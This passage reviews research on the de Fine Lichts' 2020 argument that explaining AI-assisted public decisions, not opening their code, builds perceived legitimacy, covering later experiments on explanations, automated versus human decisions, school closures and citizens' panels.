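Another objection is that a decision can satisfy the public and still lack democratic legitimacy. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024) cite the de Fine Lichts' article as one of the few works on AI and the legitimacy of public decisions, but they write about normative legitimacy. They follow the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that citizens have a fundamental interest in being treated as equals and in being able to see that they are.

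From this they derive a principle of publicity for courts and public agencies. Officials must base each decision on reasons that connect the facts of the case with the aims of the democratic lawmaker, and the people affected must have access to those reasons. Machine learning can violate both requirements. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and such cars are statistically associated with speeding. A system that classifies people by their similarity to others relies on the second kind of reason. Its workings are also opaque, partly because nobody can understand a decision by reading the numbers in a neural network and partly because companies often keep their algorithms secret.

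The bank customer's case could fall on either side of this line if a public authority were the lender. If parliament had set the collateral requirement, the authority would be applying a law to the facts of her case when it refused the loan. If the system had derived the threshold from its data, she would be more like the driver of the sports car. The explanation she received might be equally clear either way.

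In practice the two positions are closer than this suggests. Beckman and colleagues do not demand full transparency either. They accept that authorities may use opaque systems if the institutions around them are public and give reasons, the authority publicly justifies introducing the system, and appeals are not automated. The de Fine Lichts likewise want decision-makers to justify a system's goals, and the customer in their example appeals to a human clerk. The disagreement matters most when an authority gives plausible but false reasons and everyone believes them, because the authority then gains perceived legitimacy while violating the principle of publicity.

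In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise the focus on public beliefs more directly and list the 2020 article among their examples. They argue that the public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day and tend to assume computers are objective. But they defend research on what the public believes, because authorities that depend on public support can come under pressure to behave better.

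Jenny and Karl de Fine Licht could accept most of this. They recommend giving reasons rather than opening the code only as a way to gain perceived legitimacy, and they call for research on which reasons a democracy should find acceptable. The objection means that an authority cannot use their argument to show that its AI system is justified, but it does not refute the argument itself.

They also admit that their analysis builds on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses". One of the guesses is that the results of the experiments they rely on for the effects of openness, which mostly concern decisions by people, carry over to AI. They ask for research on how authorities should design justifications, and on whether the public reacts differently when an AI system rather than a person makes and explains the decision.

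## Since 2020: tests with algorithms and studies of hard decisions

Other researchers have since run several of the experiments recommended in the 2020 article. De Fine Licht returned to studying decisions made by people, especially unpopular ones such as school closures.

Research on government algorithms often divides transparency into explainability (people get understandable reasons for an algorithm's output) and accessibility (the algorithm is open to inspection). In these terms, the 2020 claim is that an authority seeking public acceptance should make its AI systems explainable but need not make them accessible to everyone.

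### Explaining an algorithm or opening it to inspection

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tests this claim most directly. Its two scenarios were a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and suspected welfare fraud, where they have much more. Explainability had a larger effect on trust than accessibility. Part of the effect extended to the human decision-maker, so an official who can pass on an explanation of the algorithm's decision may seem more trustworthy too. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, much as the effect of openness in de Fine Licht's library and traffic study depended on the policy area.

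Grimmelikhuijsen concludes that accessibility is not enough to win trust. This is weaker than the 2020 claim, because an authority could act on Grimmelikhuijsen's conclusion by both publishing the code and explaining its decisions.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. Explanations again increased trust, but accessibility mattered too, which strengthened the case for providing both. Transparency had a greater effect where officials had more discretion.

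It is unclear why being able to inspect an algorithm would make people trust it more, when hardly any of them will do so. They may consider openness fair in itself, or they may assume that someone competent will check the code for them. If they are relying on experts, an authority could perhaps gain much of the same trust by giving auditors access and telling the public about it, an approach the 2020 article allows. Neither study settles this. Making the code accessible is also less than the full transparency that the article rejects.

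In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of explanation. They built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In an experiment with 717 people, the system explained its procedure, its reasons or both. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A further experiment with 1,005 people tested specific instructions for getting the result the citizen wanted. The researchers conclude that any form of explanation helps, perhaps because people see that the government has made an effort.

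This supports the claim in the 2020 article that explanations build trust, but the test is mild because people can ignore a recommendation. Someone who has just lost a benefit may be harder to satisfy. The suggestion about effort also raises the worry about window-dressing again.

### Automated decisions compared with human ones

The de Fine Lichts had asked whether people would react differently to a decision made by a machine. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about an asylum seeker wanting to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's programme. The authority's letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

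The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, all of them told the mother that she would not get a place, and one version gave no reason. Another added only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, which did not explain the decision. A third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the daycare centres a parent has chosen. The last two versions gave this rule and also explained her own case. One gave the causal explanation that her chosen centres were full, and the other gave the counterfactual explanation that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

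Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows the increase in this average compared with a letter without reasons, across all three cases.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
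| Rule and counterfactual explanation | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and causal explanation | +0.82 | +1.22 |

People considered the automated decisions less fair overall, but explanations of the individual case raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions about one and a half times as much as that of human decisions. With these explanations, the fairness gap between human and automated decisions was about 0.2 points, compared with more than 0.47 with any of the other letters. In the asylum and university cases, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

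This result lends support to the 2020 proposal, because reasons seem to matter more when a machine decides than when a person does. It also favours the kind of explanation that the refused bank customer received, which applied a general rule to her own loan.

Henning and Langenbach note that with some machine-learning systems it is practically impossible to say which inputs caused a result, and that counterfactual explanations are a common substitute. Causal and counterfactual explanations did about equally well overall. In the daycare case, however, people rated the causal explanation significantly higher, perhaps because the counterfactual one made it sound as if the mother was to blame.

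The sentence about applicable regulations also raised the ratings. In the university case, when a human had made the decision, it raised them about as much as a full explanation of the graduate's own application. People sometimes approve when they have been given little reason to, so their approval is weak evidence that they received a good explanation.

The researchers wrote the letters, so the study does not show whether a real AI system could produce such reasons or whether those reasons would be true. No version disclosed the system's code. Participants also judged a stranger's case, which is easier to be calm about than their own. In the daycare case, people with children gave lower ratings than people without.

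### People who lose out to an algorithm

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) made the outcome more personal. They told 929 German-speaking participants that they would each join 40 others to test an AI system that would allocate tasks at work, working-time models, garden plots and kindergarten places. The other people and the AI were invented, but participants entered their preferences and watched a countdown while the group supposedly assembled. In half the cases, they got what they wanted.

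Before learning the result, one group of participants saw an empty screen, a second read a short description of the factors the system considered, and a third received a technical account of the algorithm, with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

Outcome favourability was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance, while transparency had no detectable effect on any of them. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. For acceptance, the data favoured the model without a transparency effect by roughly 300 to 1. This is evidence against such an effect, rather than just a failure to detect one, although the ratio does not measure effect size.

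Esch and colleagues expected the short description to help most when people lost. The data contradicted this expectation too, by roughly 75 to 1 for acceptance. The result is consistent with the 28 experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, in which winning mattered more than the procedure.

The study is evidence against the idea that describing an algorithm will console people. Its technical description went some way towards full transparency but did no better than an empty screen, which supports the 2020 article's doubts about openness. The study is a much weaker test of the article's own proposal. Participants read the description before they knew the outcome, so it could not tell them why they had lost, which is what the bank customer in the article learns.

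Henning and Langenbach did find that a general rule made automated decisions seem fairer, by about half a point. Timing may explain the difference, since their participants read the rule together with the refusal. Or people may care about rules when judging a stranger's case but mainly about the result when judging their own. An experiment that gave individual reasons to people who had themselves lost would help separate these explanations.

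Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested an interactive display that showed people's personal experiences of policy issues, collected by an AI interviewer, alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views, although every participant encountered decisions that went against their own preferences.

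The AI in this experiment collected people's accounts and did not have to justify a decision of its own, so the result is only indirect evidence about the 2020 claim. The result fits deliberative theory better, since participants could see why other people wanted something different. The sample is small, and participants may simply have enjoyed trying an unusual display.

### After the decision to close a school

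De Fine Licht continued her own research on losing with Esaiasson and the political scientist Mattias Agerberg. Most studies of fair procedure deal with what happens before a decision, such as whether people can speak at a hearing. In their 2022 paper, *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, the three studied what happens afterwards. They argue that a formal decision leads the people it affects to reconsider their views, which gives politicians another chance to win acceptance.

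Politicians often waste this chance. In their Swedish summary, de Fine Licht and colleagues describe municipal representatives who refer people to earlier investigations or tell them the process is over. Others appear only when angry residents demand an explanation.

The researchers identify four things decision-makers could do instead: announce the decision directly to the people affected, explain which values it is meant to serve, let those people influence how it is carried out, and compensate them for some of the harm. If a village loses its school, for instance, the municipality could let parents help organise the school buses and make sure residents still have somewhere to meet.

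De Fine Licht and colleagues tested these ideas with an invented closure of a school called Alléskolan. In one experiment, 2,911 people imagined living in the municipality, and half of them also imagined having a friend whose child went to the school. In the other, 3,704 people imagined that their own child went there. Participants gave their initial reaction to the closure, then read one of several accounts of how the municipality had handled it. The accounts varied in whether parents had been able to give their views beforehand, how the municipality announced and explained the decision, and whether parents could influence what happened next. Participants then said how far they accepted the process and the decision, and how much they trusted the decision-makers.

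The people who imagined being parents were harder to win over, as the researchers had expected, but it was among them that the hypotheses received clear support. They responded favourably when the municipality told parents directly, explained how the closure could improve teaching, and gave them a say in how to carry it out. They also preferred a municipality that had talked to parents before deciding, but the later measures helped whether or not it had done so.

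The researchers recommend compensation at the end of their summary, but they do not list it among the things they varied and report no separate result for it. It therefore remains a proposal, though it would be unsurprising if a new meeting place made a closure easier to bear.

The summary does not explain why the support was clearer among the imagined parents. One likely reason is that the measures were aimed at parents, who could use a say over the school bus, while other residents would only hear about it. People who start out angrier also have more room to soften. The result is encouraging because parents are the people a municipality most needs to persuade.

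The result is also somewhat more hopeful than those of the 28 experiments, which did not vary explanations. But with samples of this size, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that many parents came to accept the closure. De Fine Licht and colleagues stress that real political processes differ from written stories, especially when much is at stake for a community. Parents who only imagine a closure don't have to deal with its practical effects, such as getting a young child onto a bus every morning.

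Her wider project on hard decisions partly addresses this limitation. According to the University of Gothenburg, it also uses real cases, especially school closures, along with interviews and surveys of decision-makers. In 2024 she and Esaiasson published an article on how local politicians reason about such trade-offs.

### When politicians reject a citizens' panel

Decisions may be hardest to explain when politicians have asked the public for advice and then decide against it. In a conference paper, *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making*, Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien note that deliberative mini-publics have become much more common around the world. These are small groups of citizens who discuss an issue and make recommendations to governments.

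*Scaling up?* found that panels improved the wider public's view of a decision, but mostly when the decision followed their recommendations. It made no difference whether elected representatives or voters in a referendum rejected the advice. The improvement came mainly among citizens with low political trust, whom governments probably find hardest to reach by other means.

In 2025 de Fine Licht, Ine Goovaerts and Sofie Marien published a study in the *European Journal of Political Research* on how responsive communication by politicians affects perceived legitimacy when their decision clashes with a panel's outcome. This case is more demanding than an ordinary school closure because the politicians must answer residents who dislike the result and also explain why they set aside advice they invited. The 2010 draft's warning about voice with little influence applies here too.

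### The two authors' work since 2020

Karl de Fine Licht has continued to write about AI in government. In *AI in Public Decision-Making* (2025), he and Anna Folland propose a five-step framework for weighing its harms and benefits. On one account of harm they discuss, a decision to withdraw someone's benefits harms her if she would have been better off without the decision. They suggest measuring well-being with established questionnaires on people's moods, satisfaction with life, and sense of purpose.

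They also defend the principle that a harm counts for more than a benefit of the same size. An agency that uses AI to decide who is eligible for unemployment benefits should therefore work harder to avoid wrongly cutting people off than to achieve small efficiency gains for everyone else. Their worked example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

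Some values, such as accuracy and transparency, may conflict without any common standard for comparing them. In the most difficult of these conflicts, Karl de Fine Licht and Folland recommend relying on a fair procedure, and they also cite another paper he published in 2025 for this approach. The 2020 article treated fairness mainly as something that might make the public more accepting, whereas here a fair procedure helps determine what the authority ought to do, which is a question of normative legitimacy.

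Jenny de Fine Licht has since turned to other subjects. The 2020 article is the only one about AI among her publications on the University of Gothenburg's web page, though that list is incomplete. Much of her recent work concerns where public services should be located. *Location of Public Services*, her 2024 book with Karlsson and Skoog, covers legitimacy, challenges and solutions in Sweden. A 2025 chapter by the three of them, with a title that means roughly "Preferably not, but okay", is about whether people accept the closure of public services.

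In October 2025, she and Skoog also lectured on whether a public administration can be too small. *Förvaltat 2025* (2025), the magazine of her School, Förvaltningshögskolan, summarised the talk. People in Swedish debate usually assume that there is too much administration. Many municipalities think theirs works well, but small ones can depend on a handful of people for essential functions. Without enough staff, procurement and the lawful handling of individual cases may suffer. Politicians in the governing majority more often see the value of administrators, while those in opposition more often want cuts. Her colleague Jörgen Johansson spoke at the same event about digitalisation and the difficulty of seeing into algorithms.

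In September 2026 the University of Gothenburg listed three current projects for her. One continues the work on public services and is about how Sweden can provide equal access to them across the country. Another returns to a kind of openness that the authority does not control, through a study of misconduct and whistleblowing in political parties, where members may have to choose between exposing wrongdoing and staying loyal.

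She leads the third project, on how to make legitimate decisions about where to locate solar and wind power, with particular attention to the relationship between centre and periphery. She had already written a report with Rebecka Berg in 2021 on how municipalities handle the period after a wind power decision. As with a school closure, most of the burden of a wind farm may fall on a local group while many others benefit.
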